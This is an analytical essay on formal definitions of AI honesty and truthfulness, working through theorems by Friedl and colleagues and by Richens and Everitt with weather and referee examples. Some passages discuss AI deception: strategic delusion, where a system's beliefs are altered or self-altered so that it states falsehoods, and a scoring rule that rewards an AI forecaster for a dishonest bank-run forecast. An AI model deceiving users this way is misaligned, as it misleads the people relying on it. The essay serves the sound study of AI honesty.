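The second referee's suspicion might rest only on a rumour he never tried to check. His calls would still be honest under Friedl and colleagues' definition, which takes the agent's model as given, regardless of how the agent arrived at it. Many people, however, would hesitate to call him honest.

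Brown, in *Epistemic Diligence and Honesty*, raises this problem for the philosopher Christian Miller's definition of honesty as "reliably not intentionally distorting the facts as the agent sees them". She imagines a doctor whose patient asks about an exercise therapy for low mood. The doctor vaguely remembers a moderately positive tweet about it, has never looked at the clinical evidence, and replies that it is supposed to be good. She isn't lying, because she thinks the therapy will probably help. Nor is she bullshitting, which to philosophers means speaking without caring whether what one says is true. (In the Miller's Book Review interview *Can We Be Honest*, Miller gives AI systems' invented citations as an example of bullshit.) But the doctor implies that she knows more than she does, which Brown calls a failure of "epistemic diligence". Brown is more lenient towards a philosopher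 who gives a muddled account of how aeroplanes fly, because nobody takes him for an expert.

Brown considers several ways to deal with the doctor:

- The doctor may report her belief if she adds that it comes from a tweet. This is compatible with Miller's definition, since hiding the source would distort the facts about her own knowledge.
- Honesty itself requires diligence, so the doctor's answer is not honest.
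- The answer is honest in a sense, but honesty is a virtue only when diligence accompanies it.

She wants diligence somewhere in the account because honesty gets its value from the value of having true beliefs, so faithfully passing on beliefs that one had no good reason to form has little merit. Friedl and colleagues' agent cannot take the first option, because its answers name a single value and leave no room for a caveat about where the belief came from.

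Self-deception makes the problem worse. A referee who wants the home team to win might talk himself into believing in the bribes before each match and drop the belief afterwards. Every call he made would be honest. Evans and colleagues worry about an AI version of this in their discussion of strategic delusion. A developer could temporarily change a system's beliefs so that it was deluded where that would mislead users most and cause the system the fewest problems. Systems might even learn to change their own beliefs in order to state falsehoods.

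#### Honesty as aiming at the truth

Dougherty thinks that definitions like Miller's are incomplete because an act is honest only if the speaker intends to express what is true. A defender of Miller could say that honest speakers aim only to express their beliefs, but Dougherty answers that to believe something is to believe that it is true. Even someone who says "I believe Frida is innocent" intends to express a truth about her own mind.

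He compares honesty with belief. A belief can be false, but beliefs aim at truth, so the best beliefs are true. In the same way, an honest statement can be false, but an *ideally* honest statement is true. As further support, he notes that people value each other's honesty mainly because it lets them find out about the world, not just about what others think.

Dougherty distinguishes ideal honesty from *complete* honesty, which means being as honest as one's present capacities allow, and he does not conclude that someone with false beliefs is dishonest. Someone who avoids buying unhealthy food by staying out of the shop may be completely self-controlled, but ideal self-control would let him go in and still resist. Likewise, the first referee is completely but not ideally honest when he follows a mistaken flag.

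Dougherty accepts that a subjective condition can separate honest acts from dishonest ones, so his argument leaves Friedl and colleagues' definition in place as a minimum standard. It is less clear that truth makes an act *more* honest. Suppose the first referee follows two flags in the same frame of mind, and one flag is mistaken. Dougherty's view implies that only the call based on the correct flag could be ideally honest, although the referee did nothing to cause the difference. It seems more natural to say that he was equally honest both times and luckier once. Falling short of the ideal also doesn't show that a referee was careless, because a careful referee with fallible linesmen falls short of it too.

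#### Honesty and care as separate demands

Another option is to leave the definition of honesty unchanged and also require care. Bernard Williams separates the two in his last book, discussed in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Truth and Truthfulness*. His two virtues of truthfulness are Accuracy, which means investigating carefully before believing something, and Sincerity, which means telling others what one really believes. Levine explains in *Bernard Williams on truth as a virtue of the humanities* that people need both, because sincerity is not much use if one's beliefs are childish fantasies, and neither is a hard-won understanding that one keeps to oneself.

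An agent can be both sincere and careful and still say something false. In an example from Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a lookout shouts that a bear is coming whenever an enemy approaches in a convincing bear suit. The lookout is sincere and as careful as anyone could expect, but the warning is false. The first referee is in the same position, while the doctor with the half-remembered tweet is sincere but not careful.

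Keeping the demands separate accommodates most of Brown's objection. The doctor did something wrong, and the patient is entitled to complain, but about the doctor's failure to check rather than dishonesty. The separation also keeps the distinction between honesty and truth useful in practice, because a system that faithfully reports carelessly formed beliefs needs a different fix from one that misreports carefully formed beliefs. The drawback is that a system's honesty is only weak evidence that people should rely on it.

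### Negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues' proposed ban on negligent falsehoods would require AI systems to be careful but not perfectly accurate. An evaluator would decide whether a system should have recognised that its statement was likely to be false by considering the information it had, how well AI systems of the day understand the topic, and the field's standards of evidence. The evaluator would not consider why the system made the statement.

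The test separates the two referees, although both are honest. If 20 per cent of players are offside, the first referee's call after a flag has only a 4 per cent chance of being wrong. Any error comes from a source he had good reason to trust, and Evans and colleagues would not penalise a system for that. The second referee's call contradicts reports that anyone familiar with his linesmen would have believed, and his sincerity does not excuse him. A convincing newspaper report about bribes might. But if a company fed its own system such a story, Evans and colleagues would hold the company responsible, so it would gain much less from deliberately deluding the system.

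Judging the first referee is harder if only 0.5 per cent of players are offside. After a flag, his best answer is "onside", but it has a one in three chance of being false. Evans and colleagues say that even a statement that is probably true could be unacceptable if it conveys much more confidence than is justified. They expect a system in this position to express its uncertainty or decline to answer. But a referee has to make a decision, and Friedl and colleagues' agent has to name a value. Such an agent can always answer honestly, but under a strict standard it would sometimes have no acceptable answer.

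Avoiding negligent falsehoods takes less knowledge than being truthful and more care than being honest, but a system that avoids them may still be dishonest. The frightened referee who lets the goal stand is dishonest because he believes the opposite of what he says, but what he says is true, so it is not a negligent falsehood.

Evans and colleagues would also judge a system's negligence partly by comparing it with other systems. If every system at the time had learned the same false story about the linesmen from the same sources, a system that repeated it might not count as negligent until another system could identify it as false. Evans and colleagues expect the minimum standard to rise as AI improves.

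## When do honest and truthful answers coincide?

An honest agent can be wrong because it observes too little, or because its model of the world misleads it. Friedl and colleagues prove that if neither problem arises, being honest and being truthful come to the same thing (Theorem 4.1 in their paper, with fuller versions in Theorems 7.2 and 7.3). Suppose that someone asks about a variable Y and that two conditions hold:

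1. In the objective model M*, the agent's observation settles the value of Y.
2. The agent performs well under a wide range of distributional shifts. Under each of them, it loses less than some small amount δ* of expected utility compared with the best possible policy.

Then, given some further assumptions about the environment, the policies that are honest about Y are exactly the truthful ones. An answer can still be honest and true, or dishonest and false, but honest mistakes and accidental truths no longer occur.

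The theorem does not imply that capable agents are honest. For example, a weather reporter might earn a point for every *false* answer about whether the sun is shining. It needs an accurate model to do well, and it does best by saying the opposite of what it believes. Such an agent can meet both conditions while being neither honest nor truthful.

### Guessable and knowable variables

Friedl and colleagues define the first condition in two ways. A variable Y is *knowable* if, for every observation o that has positive probability in M*, there is a value y_o such that

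Pr*(Y = y_o | o) = 1

It is *guessable* if, for every such observation, there is a value y_o that meets two requirements:

- (a) It is the single most likely value: Pr*(Y = y_o | o) > Pr*(Y = ŷ | o) for every other value ŷ.
- (b) It is almost certainly the true value: Pr*(o and Y ≠ y_o) = 0.

Both definitions refer only to the objective model, so they describe the agent's position regardless of what it believes. The referee with perfect linesmen is in a position to know whether a player is offside even though he distrusts them, but the referee whose linesmen err 1 per cent of the time is not.

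A latent variable can be knowable. Some weather stations measure sunshine with a glass ball that focuses the sun's rays and burns a mark on a card. Suppose such a recorder marks the card if and only if the sun is shining at noon. An agent that sees the card can then know whether the sun was shining at noon without observing the sunshine itself.

Sunshine is not guessable for an agent that has only the thermometer from the earlier example. After a warm reading, "sunny" is the single most likely value, with a probability of two thirds, so requirement (a) holds. Requirement (b) fails because 20 per cent of noons are both warm and overcast. "Guessable" is therefore much stronger than it sounds, since it excludes variables that an agent can guess well but not infallibly.

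Guessability and knowability are the same condition (Lemma 2). Friedl and colleagues introduce guessability because knowability looks too strong. An honest agent only has to report the most likely value, which can be correct even if the agent is not sure of it.

Suppose first that Y is guessable, and take any observation o with positive probability. By requirement (b),

Pr*(Y ≠ y_o | o) = Pr*(o and Y ≠ y_o) / Pr*(o) = 0 / Pr*(o) = 0

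so Y = y_o has probability 1 given o, and Y is knowable.

Now suppose that Y is knowable. Given o, the value y_o has probability 1 and every other value has probability 0, which gives requirement (a). Requirement (b) follows by multiplication:

Pr*(o and Y ≠ y_o) = Pr*(o) · Pr*(Y ≠ y_o | o) = Pr*(o) · 0 = 0

The first half of the proof uses only (b), so (a) is redundant. Knowability cannot be weakened as attempted because (b) allows no error. A weaker condition would fail anyway, since no policy about Y is truthful if the same observation can occur with different true values of Y.

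### What counts as performing well

Knowability ensures that an agent with a correct model would always guess correctly. The second condition has to ensure that the agent's own model is close enough to the correct one. For this, Friedl and colleagues rely on *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), which proves that an agent must learn the causes and effects in its environment to cope with a large enough set of new conditions.

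The new conditions are *local interventions*. A local intervention on a variable V applies a function f to its value without regard to any other variable. If pa stands for the values of V's parents, the new probabilities are

P(v | pa; σ) = sum of P(v′ | pa) over all values v′ with f(v′) = v

A wind gauge that jams and always shows "no wind" is an example of a local intervention, with f as a constant function. So is a thermometer that starts to read two degrees too high. Making the temperature depend on the wind is not a local intervention. If temperature already influenced wind, this change would create a loop, so we would need to know which way the arrows run to tell whether the change was possible. Local interventions avoid this problem, which matters in a proof about whether agents learn the arrows.

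Richens and Everitt also allow *mixtures*, in which one intervention happens with probability q and another with probability 1 − q, and they allow some of the agent's inputs to be hidden from it. The agent knows which shift or mixture it faces, which makes its task easier than it would be in practice. This strengthens the result, because an agent without that information would need at least the same knowledge to handle the shifts.

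They measure performance by *regret*, the expected utility that an agent loses by following its policy π instead of an optimal policy π*:

δ = E[U | π*] − E[U | π]

With the thermometer, the best policy for answering whether it is sunny is right 70 per cent of the time. An agent that always answers "sunny" is right 50 per cent of the time, so if each correct answer earns one point, its regret is 0.2. In Friedl and colleagues' theorem, an agent meets the capability threshold δ* if its regret is below δ* under every mixture of local interventions.

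This covers interventions on variables that the agent cannot see. Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward whose patients have received a treatment that cures some hidden diseases and causes side effects. The doctor cannot experiment on the new patients to find out what works. To keep making good decisions, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases and their symptoms affect each other.

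### Reading probabilities from an agent's answers

Richens and Everitt's first theorem concerns agents with no regret. Suppose an observer knows the agent's utility function and which variables exist, but not how those variables are related, and can see which policy the agent adopts under each mixture of local interventions. Richens and Everitt prove that, in almost all environments that meet certain assumptions, the observer can use these policies to work out every arrow and probability among the variables that influence the utility.

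The method relies on finding the point at which the agent changes its answer. Suppose it is sunny at noon on five days in eight, and the weather reporter knows this but the observer does not. The reporter earns one point for a correct answer about sunshine and none for a wrong one. The observer hides all the instruments and sets up a mixture in which the weather takes its natural course with probability q and the sky is forced to be overcast with probability 1 − q.

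Let p be the natural probability of sunshine. Under the mixture, the probability of sunshine is qp, so the best answer is "sunny" if qp is above one half and "overcast" if it is below. The observer tries different values of q and finds that the answer changes at q = 0.8. At that point the two answers must be equally good, so

0.8 · p = 1/2, which gives p = 0.625

The observer has learned that five noons in eight are sunny from an agent that never stated a probability.

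A similar mixture reveals how sunshine affects the thermometer. The observer now lets the agent see the thermometer and nothing else. With probability q, something forces the sun to shine and leaves the thermometer alone. With probability 1 − q, something forces both an overcast sky and a warm reading. Let t be the probability of a warm reading when the sun is shining. After a warm reading, "sunny" is the better answer if

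q · t > 1 − q

If the answer changes at q = 5/9, the observer can infer that t = (4/9) / (5/9) = 0.8. If the answer changes at q = 5/7 when "sunny" and "overcast" swap roles, the probability of a warm reading under an overcast sky is (2/7) / (5/7) = 0.4. Because the observer *imposed* both sky conditions, the difference between the two probabilities means there must be a causal arrow from sunshine to the thermometer.

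Richens and Everitt's proof generalises this method. They mix the situation they want to learn about with one in which they fix every variable. Let a be the expected advantage of one answer over another in the first situation, and b its advantage in the second. Where the agent changes from one to the other,

q · a + (1 − q) · b = 0, so a = −b · (1 − q) / q

The observer can calculate b from the utility function alone and get q from the agent's behaviour, which together give a. The observer can also fix most of the other variables so that a contains only one unknown probability. The proof starts with the variables that affect the utility directly and works backwards along the arrows, using the probabilities already found to calculate the next ones.

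#### Agents that make mistakes

No real agent is optimal under every shift, so Richens and Everitt's second theorem allows for some regret. In the first example above, the expected scores for "sunny" and "overcast" are qp and 1 − qp. An agent with regret of up to δ might therefore give either answer whenever these scores differ by no more than δ. It may switch answers slightly before or after q = 0.8, and the observer's estimate of p will then be slightly wrong.

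| Regret allowed | Where the answer may change | Observer's estimate of p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | q = 0.8 | 0.625 |
| 0.01 | q between 0.792 and 0.808 | between 0.619 and 0.631 |
| 0.05 | q between 0.76 and 0.84 | between 0.595 and 0.658 |

Allowing five times as much regret makes the largest possible error about five times as large. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, the observer can reconstruct an approximate model in which no probability is off by more than γ(δ), where γ(0) = 0 and γ(δ) grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. The reconstruction may miss an arrow whose influence is weak enough to be mistaken for the agent's errors, but it never adds a false one, because the observer draws an arrow only when the evidence for it exceeds the possible error.

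They also prove a converse. Someone with an approximate causal model can use it to find policies with low regret, which is again proportional to the model's errors when those errors are small. An approximately correct causal model is therefore necessary and sufficient for performing well under all these shifts.

#### The simulation

Richens and Everitt tested the reconstruction on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had a decision with two options and two hidden binary variables, X and Y. They suggest thinking of X and Y as diseases that a doctor can cure but not observe, and the decision as whether to prescribe a painkiller. They chose the probabilities, the utilities and the direction of the arrow between X and Y at random. The procedure then had to recover the arrow and the probabilities from the agent's decisions under different interventions.

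Richens and Everitt simulated imperfect agents by working out the better of two decisions and letting the agent choose at random whenever the worse one was within the permitted regret. They expressed this limit as a share of the difference in expected utility between the two decisions before any shift. With a limit of 30 per cent, the procedure still identified the correct causal structure in about 90 per cent of the environments, compared with 50 per cent for guessing the direction of the arrow. The errors seemed to grow more slowly than the regret. In a few cases, sampling error led the procedure to return an impossible probability, and they replaced its output with a random guess.

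These results suggest that the method tolerates more regret than the theorem guarantees, since the theorem's proportional error bound applies only when regret is small. But the environments were tiny, and Richens and Everitt did not train the agents but calculated their decisions from the true probabilities. The simulation therefore shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent that behaves well, but not that training produces such agents. It also doesn't test the theorem about honesty, because the simulated agents observed nothing before deciding, so the hidden variables were knowable only where chance had made one of them certain.

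### From low regret to true best guesses

Friedl and colleagues treat the model an observer could reconstruct from the agent's policies as the agent's subjective model, M^A. This goes beyond Richens and Everitt's result, which shows that the policies contain the same information as an approximate causal model, but not that the agent consults such a model when it answers a question. If an agent's beliefs could differ from what its policies imply, the proof would not apply to those beliefs.

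Given this step, the proof traces how errors in the agent's model affect its credences. The sunshine recorder makes the stages easier to follow. Suppose that half of all noons are sunny and that the recorder is perfect, but that each of the agent's probabilities is wrong by 0.1. It believes that 40 per cent of noons are sunny, and that the recorder marks the card on 90 per cent of sunny noons and 10 per cent of overcast ones. (These figures are invented, as Friedl and colleagues give no numerical example.)

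**1. Each probability in the model is nearly right.** By Richens and Everitt's second theorem, there is a constant C such that, for every value c of every chance variable,

|Pr^A(c | pa) − Pr*(c | pa)| ≤ Cδ

when δ is small. In the example, the error is 0.1 for each probability.

**2. The probability of each combination of events is nearly right.** The probability that several things happen together is a product of probabilities from the model. The true probability of sunshine and a marked card is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and the agent's figure is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The difference splits into one part for each error:

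0.5 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = (0.5 − 0.4) × 1 + 0.4 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.1 + 0.04

The same trick works for a product of any length. If a₁, …, a_k are the agent's probabilities and b₁, …, b_k the true ones, the difference between the products is the sum over i of

(a_i − b_i) · a₁ ⋯ a_{i−1} · b_{i+1} ⋯ b_k

Each term contains one small error multiplied by probabilities. Friedl and colleagues sum these terms over all combinations of values that lead to a given outcome, and show that each variable contributes at most Cδ times the number of values it can take. The bound on the total error is therefore still proportional to δ, but it is looser when the environment has more variables or the variables can take more values. The bound applies to both the joint probability of Y and the observation and the probability of the observation alone.

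**3. The agent's credence is nearly right.** The credence is the ratio of these two probabilities:

Pr^A(y | o) = Pr^A(y and o) / Pr^A(o)

The agent gives a probability of 0.36 to sunshine with a marked card, and 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 to an overcast sky with a marked card. When it sees a mark, its credence in sunshine is 0.36 / 0.42, or about 0.86, but the correct figure is 1. A ratio of two nearly correct numbers is nearly correct as long as the denominator is not too close to zero. This is why the theorem covers only observations that have positive probability in M*. There are finitely many of these, so one of them is the least likely, and a threshold strict enough for that observation works for all the others.

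**4. The true value has a credence above one half.** Because Y is knowable, the true value has probability 1 given the observation. By the third step, the agent's credence in the true value is therefore at least 1 − Kδ for some constant K. If δ is below 1/(2K), this credence is above one half, so it is higher than the credence in any other value. This gives the threshold δ*. When there are three or more possible values, a lower credence can be enough, because the true value only needs a higher credence than each of the others.

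**5. The best guess is true.** If the agent's single best guess after every observation that can occur is the true value of Y, honest and truthful policies must both give that answer with probability 1. The two definitions are then met by the same policies, apart from what a policy prescribes for observations that never occur.

If the agent in the example sees no mark, its credence in an overcast sky is 0.54 / 0.58, or about 0.93, so its best guess is true in that case too. The agent therefore gives true answers whenever it is honest, although its model is wrong in every detail.

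#### How accurate the model must be

Friedl and colleagues prove that a threshold exists but do not calculate it for any environment. For the sunshine recorder, it is easy to work out how accurate the agent's probabilities must be. Suppose that a proportion s of noons are sunny, where s is at most one half, and that each of the agent's probabilities can be wrong by as much as ε. In the worst case, the agent underestimates how often the sun shines and how reliable the recorder is. When it sees a marked card, its best guess is still "sunny" if

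(s − ε)(1 − ε) > (1 − s + ε)ε

which simplifies to ε < s/2. If half of all noons are sunny, errors of almost 0.25 do no harm. If only 1 per cent are sunny, the errors must stay below 0.005. An agent that believed the sun shone on 0.4 per cent of noons, and that the recorder wrongly marked the card on 0.6 per cent of overcast ones, would see a mark and honestly answer "overcast". Each of its figures would be within one percentage point of the truth.

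The required accuracy therefore depends on how rare the observations are. An agent that is very good on average can still make honest mistakes in unusual situations, because errors there reduce its expected utility only slightly. The theorem rules out these mistakes by setting the threshold low enough for the rarest observation that can occur.

### What the theorem assumes

Most of the theorem's remaining assumptions come from Richens and Everitt. Three of them concern the agent's task:

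| Assumption | What it requires | Example that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Domain dependence | No single policy is best for all the probabilities that the environment could have. | The agent earns a point for saying "sunny" whatever the weather. |
| Unmediated decision | The answer affects the score directly and does not influence anything else on which the score depends. | A storm warning keeps people at home, and the score depends on the number of accidents. |
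| One decision and one utility | The agent makes a single decision, and a single variable gives the score. | The agent's first answer determines what the user asks next, and each answer earns a separate score. |

Domain dependence is needed because an agent that can do well without knowing its environment may not have learned anything about it. It also guarantees that the observer can always find a mixture that makes the agent change its answer. The second assumption fits ordinary prediction and classification, where labelling a picture does not change what it shows, but not most tasks in which an agent acts on its surroundings. Richens and Everitt expect their results to extend to such tasks because they use the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs. Friedl and colleagues cite later work by Ceriscioli and Mohan that partly extends the results in this way.

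The theorem also holds only for "almost all" environments. The exceptions are environments whose probabilities and utilities happen to fit together exactly. For example, a hidden variable might change the spread of some quantity but not its average, while the expected score depends only on the average. We could then learn nothing about the hidden variable from the agent's choices. If the probabilities and utilities were drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the chance of getting an exception would be zero. But when Y is latent, knowability is itself such an exact coincidence, because it requires some probabilities to be exactly 0 or 1. So "almost all" does not by itself guarantee that the theorem covers the environments it is about.

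Friedl and colleagues apply the bound on errors to every chance variable, but Richens and Everitt establish it only for variables that influence the utility. Suppose that sunshine determines whether visitors to a nearby beach get sunburnt, and that sunburn has no effect on the instruments or the score. The weather reporter could have a perfect record and still be completely wrong about sunburn, even if sunburn could be inferred from the sunshine recorder. The proof therefore needs Y to influence the score. Sunshine meets this condition in the original weather example because it affects the measurements on which the score depends.

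## How far does the coincidence result reach?

Friedl and colleagues prove that honest and truthful policies coincide when a capable agent's observation determines the answer. Few real questions meet that condition. If a sunshine recorder fails to mark the card on one sunny noon in a million, whether the sun was shining at noon is no longer knowable, and no policy about it is truthful. But an honest agent that reads the card is almost never wrong. A more useful version of the theorem would compare the honest policy with the most accurate policy available, not a perfect one.

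### When the observation leaves room for doubt

Friedl and colleagues do not state such a version, but it follows from the early steps of their proof. Those steps show that a low-regret agent's credences are close to the true probabilities, and they do not assume that Y is knowable. Suppose that after an observation o none of the agent's credences is off by more than e:

|Pr^A(Y = y | o) − Pr*(Y = y | o)| ≤ e for every value y

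Let y₁ be the value with the highest true probability, and suppose that it leads every other value by more than 2e. The agent underestimates y₁ by at most e and overestimates any rival y by at most e, so

Pr^A(y₁ | o) ≥ Pr*(y₁ | o) − e > Pr*(y | o) + e ≥ Pr^A(y | o)

The only honest answer is then y₁, which is also the answer most likely to be true.

If the lead is smaller, the honest answer may be some other value ŷ. But the agent must consider ŷ at least as likely as y₁, so

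Pr*(ŷ | o) ≥ Pr^A(ŷ | o) − e ≥ Pr^A(y₁ | o) − e ≥ Pr*(y₁ | o) − 2e

Honesty lowers accuracy by at most 2e after this observation. If the bound e holds after every observation, the honest policy's overall accuracy is within 2e of the best possible.

With the thermometer from the earlier example, sunshine has a probability of 2/3 after a warm reading and 1/4 after a cold one. The more likely value therefore leads by 1/3 after a warm reading and by 1/2 after a cold one. An agent whose credences are off by less than 1/6 gives the more likely answer after either reading, so it reaches the best possible accuracy of 70 per cent. The agent that misjudges its thermometer is off by 1/3 after a warm reading, and its honest policy is right on only 30 per cent of noons.

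The original theorem is the special case where Y is knowable. The true value then has probability 1 and every other value has probability 0, so errors below one half in the agent's probabilities don't change its honest answer. When the top two values are almost equally likely, much smaller errors can change the answer, but the new answer is almost as likely to be right. For example, if the true probabilities of 10, 20 and 30 °C are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, errors of 0.03 can change the honest answer from 10 to 20 °C, which lowers its chance of being right by 5 percentage points. This bound treats all mistakes as equally bad, so it is less reassuring where one kind of mistake is far more harmful than another.

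### Rare observations

Credences are least reliable after rare observations, because the proof obtains them by dividing by the probability of the observation. Suppose that each joint probability in the agent's model, such as that of sunshine together with a marked card, may be off by 0.01. An observation o occurs with probability r and establishes that Y = y*. The true joint probability with o is therefore r for y* and 0 for any other value. The agent may instead assign r − 0.01 to y* and 0.01 to another value, which makes its best guess false if r is below 0.02. At r = 0.015, for example, it assigns 0.005 to y* and 0.01 to the other value, so after observing o its credence in y* is at most one third, even though o makes y* certain.

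Most single observations have a probability far below 2 per cent. A weather report with three measurements, each with 20 possible values, can take 8,000 forms, and at most 50 of them can have a probability of 2 per cent or more. A language model that reads long documents will hardly ever see the same one twice. If documents can be any length, there may be no rarest observation, and the proof by Friedl and colleagues then gives no capability threshold.

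A better bound holds if the errors are small in total and not just individually. For the agent to guess wrongly after o, its joint probability for some false value must be at least as high as the one for the true value. These probabilities should be 0 and r respectively, so their errors must add up to at least r. The combined probability of all the observations that mislead the agent therefore cannot exceed the sum of all the errors in its joint probabilities. An agent whose errors sum to 0.01 gives false honest answers at most 1 per cent of the time, however many rare observations there are. But it might still be wrong every time about one unusual kind of report, and its users might consult it mainly about such reports.

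### Truthfulness under every shift

A mild shift is enough to show that no agent can be truthful about a latent variable, although the earlier argument used a drastic one. Suppose the sunshine recorder is the agent's only instrument and jams so that it marks every card. This is a local intervention, the kind that appears in the theorem. Half of the marked cards now come from overcast noons, so any answer the agent gives about sunshine is wrong half the time. The agent can still be honest, so the theorem can equate only the policies of honest and truthful agents in a given environment, not the agents themselves.

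If an agent has a perfect model, its honest policy stays truthful under every shift that leaves Y knowable. No regret threshold above zero is enough to guarantee the same for a capable agent.

Suppose the recorder is perfect, but the agent believes that it wrongly marks the card on one overcast noon in 1,000. The agent is right about everything else. Now a shift makes sunshine so rare that it occurs on one noon in 2,000. A mark still proves that the sun was shining, but when the agent sees one, it compares

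- sunshine and a mark: 0.0005 × 1 = 0.0005
- an overcast sky and a mark: 0.9995 × 0.001 ≈ 0.001

The agent's credence in sunshine is about one third, so its honest answer is "overcast", which is false every time a mark appears. If correct answers earn one point, the agent loses only one point in 2,000 noons this way. An agent that expected false marks on one overcast noon in a million would remain truthful under this shift, but it would fail in the same way if sunshine became rarer still. The threshold δ* depends on the environment, and no single threshold works for all the shifts that leave Y knowable. For any agent to satisfy a definition of a truthful agent, the definition would have to list the shifts it covers.

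### Facts that make no difference to the score

The theorem also needs Y to influence the agent's score, as the earlier example of the sunburnt beach visitors showed. Friedl and colleagues do not mention this requirement, probably because of how Richens and Everitt word their results. Their theorem about optimal agents promises to recover only the *ancestors* of the utility, meaning the variables from which a chain of arrows leads to it. Their theorem about agents with some regret states its error bound for every variable. But its proof reuses the steps of the first proof, which deal with two groups of variables:

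- those that influence the utility by a route that bypasses the agent's decision
- those that influence it only through what the agent observes and then decides.

Neither group includes sunburn, so the second theorem seems broader than its proof supports. One of Richens and Everitt's diagrams contains a variable like sunburn, and they leave it out of what a robust agent must learn.

The second group includes some variables that don't affect which answer is correct. For example, dirt on the recorder's glass affects whether the card gets a mark, but not whether the sun is shining. An agent that copes with every change in the amount of dirt has to know how dirt affects the marks. The theorem can therefore cover hidden causes of the agent's evidence, but it covers hidden consequences of the weather, such as sunburn or an icy road, only if they affect the evidence or the score.

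One reply is that broad training makes almost everything relevant to the score. A language model learns to predict what people write, including what they write about sunburn. Friedl and colleagues likewise expect that, for systems trained to carry out tasks in the world, the training score will combine the reward for answers with the pretraining objective.

But a variable that barely affects the score gets only a weak guarantee. In Richens and Everitt's method, the observer calculates a probability by dividing by how much the variable changes one answer's advantage over another, so when that change is small, a little regret leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose a correct answer about sunburn earns 0.01 points and a correct answer about anything else earns 1. An agent that tosses a coin whenever someone asks about sunburn loses on average at most 0.005 points per question compared with one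 that always knows the answer, even if every question is about sunburn after a shift. With a regret threshold of 0.01, this agent would count as capable.

### Does the agent believe the model in its policy?

The proof also relies on inferring what an agent believes from the model that its policy implies. Richens and Everitt deliberately do not specify how the agent arrives at its policy, and in people the implied model and the beliefs can differ. For example, a cyclist turns left by first steering slightly to the right, which makes the bicycle lean to the left. A careful observer could work this out from the way she rides. But if someone asks her how she turns left, she may sincerely reply that she just steers left, and deny that she steers right first.

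A defender of the theorem could define an agent's beliefs as the model its policy implies, so that the step from policy to belief holds by definition. But this definition also makes the cyclist's reply dishonest, although most people would say she doesn't know how she rides. Whether the definition is acceptable for an AI system depends on which theory of belief one accepts.

Another defence is that no finite system can store a separate policy for each of the infinitely many possible shifts, or mixtures of interventions. It has to calculate its policies from something more compact, and a causal model is the obvious candidate. This makes it plausible that a robust agent contains such a model, but not that it uses the model for every purpose. A system might need an accurate model in the component that handles the tasks it is scored on, but not in another component that answers questions by imitating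 its training text.

The gap is smallest when the agent's score depends directly on its answers about Y. The answers are then part of the policy, and a separate component that answered badly would lower the agent's score. This applies to questions about the temperature but not to questions about sunshine, which the developers cannot check. For such questions the theorem needs a further premise about how the agent produces its answers, and low regret on other questions doesn't establish that premise.

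### Forecasts that change what happens

The theorem assumes that the agent's answer has no influence on the facts that determine its score. A published forecast of a bank run breaks this assumption. Suppose that a newspaper's AI must print either "run" or "no run", and that its readers act on what they read. The following invented figures describe two towns:

| | Probability of a run if it prints "run" | Probability of a run if it prints "no run" | Honest answers |
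|---|---|---|---|
| Town with nervous depositors | 0.9 | 0.1 | both |
| Town with a watchful central bank | 0.2 | 0.7 | neither |

In the first town, a prediction of a run sends depositors to withdraw their money, and a reassuring forecast stops them from doing so. Whichever forecast the AI prints, it will consider that forecast likely to come true. Both forecasts are honest and right 90 per cent of the time, so honesty gives the AI no reason to choose the one that protects the bank.

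In the second town, the central bank steps in if the AI predicts a run, but leaves the bank without help if the AI predicts no run. Whichever forecast the AI prints, it will then expect the opposite, so it has no honest answer. This contradicts the claim by Friedl and colleagues that honesty is always attainable. Their claim holds only for questions whose answers don't affect the facts.

These verdicts assume that the AI's credence takes its own answer into account. The original definition uses the credence given the observation alone, and in these towns that credence depends on how often the AI expects to print each answer. Suppose that in the second town the AI prints "run" with probability 0.4. The overall probability of a run is then 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.5. Both outcomes are equally likely, so both answers count as honest, but the forecast is right only 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 26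 per cent of the time. A more sensible definition calls an answer honest if it is the most likely value given both the observation and the fact that the agent gives this answer.

#### Reporting a probability instead

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, adopt a standard of this kind for forecasters who report probabilities. A *performative* prediction is one that influences the outcome it predicts. They write f(p) for the forecaster's belief after reporting p, and treat a report as honest if it is a *fixed point*, meaning that f(p) = p. If f is continuous, at least one fixed point exists. There is exactly one if, for some constant k < 1, changing the report by any amount changes the belief by at most k times that amount.

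The AI in the second town can be honest if it can report a probability. Suppose printing a probability of p leads to a run with probability 0.7 − 0.5p, which matches the table at p = 1 and p = 0. The printed probability equals the actual one at the fixed point, p = 0.7/1.5, so the AI can honestly print "47 per cent".

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate their definition with a bank whose depositors respond as follows:

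f(p) = p − (3/2)(p − 1/10)(p − 3/5)(p − 9/10)

The product is zero at 10, 60 and 90 per cent, so all three forecasts are honest, but the 60 per cent forecast is unstable. If the newspaper prints 50 per cent, the probability of a run is 47.6 per cent, and if it prints 80 per cent, the probability is 82.1 per cent. If it kept replacing its forecast with the probability that the last one produced, it would end up near 10 per cent if it started below 60 and near 90 per cent if it started above 60.

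#### What scoring rules reward

A *proper scoring rule* awards points so that forecasters who cannot influence the outcome do best by reporting their true credences. The quadratic rule, for example, awards a forecast p 2p − p² − (1 − p)² points if there is a run and 2(1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)² if there is not.

In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank example, an honest forecast of 10 or 90 per cent has an expected score of 0.82, compared with 0.52 for an honest forecast of 60 per cent. The rule favours honest forecasts that make the outcome more predictable. But a dishonest forecast can score even higher. Printing "100 per cent" makes the probability of a run 94.6 per cent, so the forecast is not a fixed point, yet its expected score is 2 × 0.946 − 1 = 0.892. No other forecast has a higher expected score. The rule therefore rewards the newspaper's AI for announcing that a bank run is certain, which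 helps cause one.

Differentiating the expected score with respect to p shows where the incentive comes from. If f′(p) is the rate at which the probability of a run changes with the forecast, the derivative is

4(f(p) − p) + (4p − 2) · f′(p)

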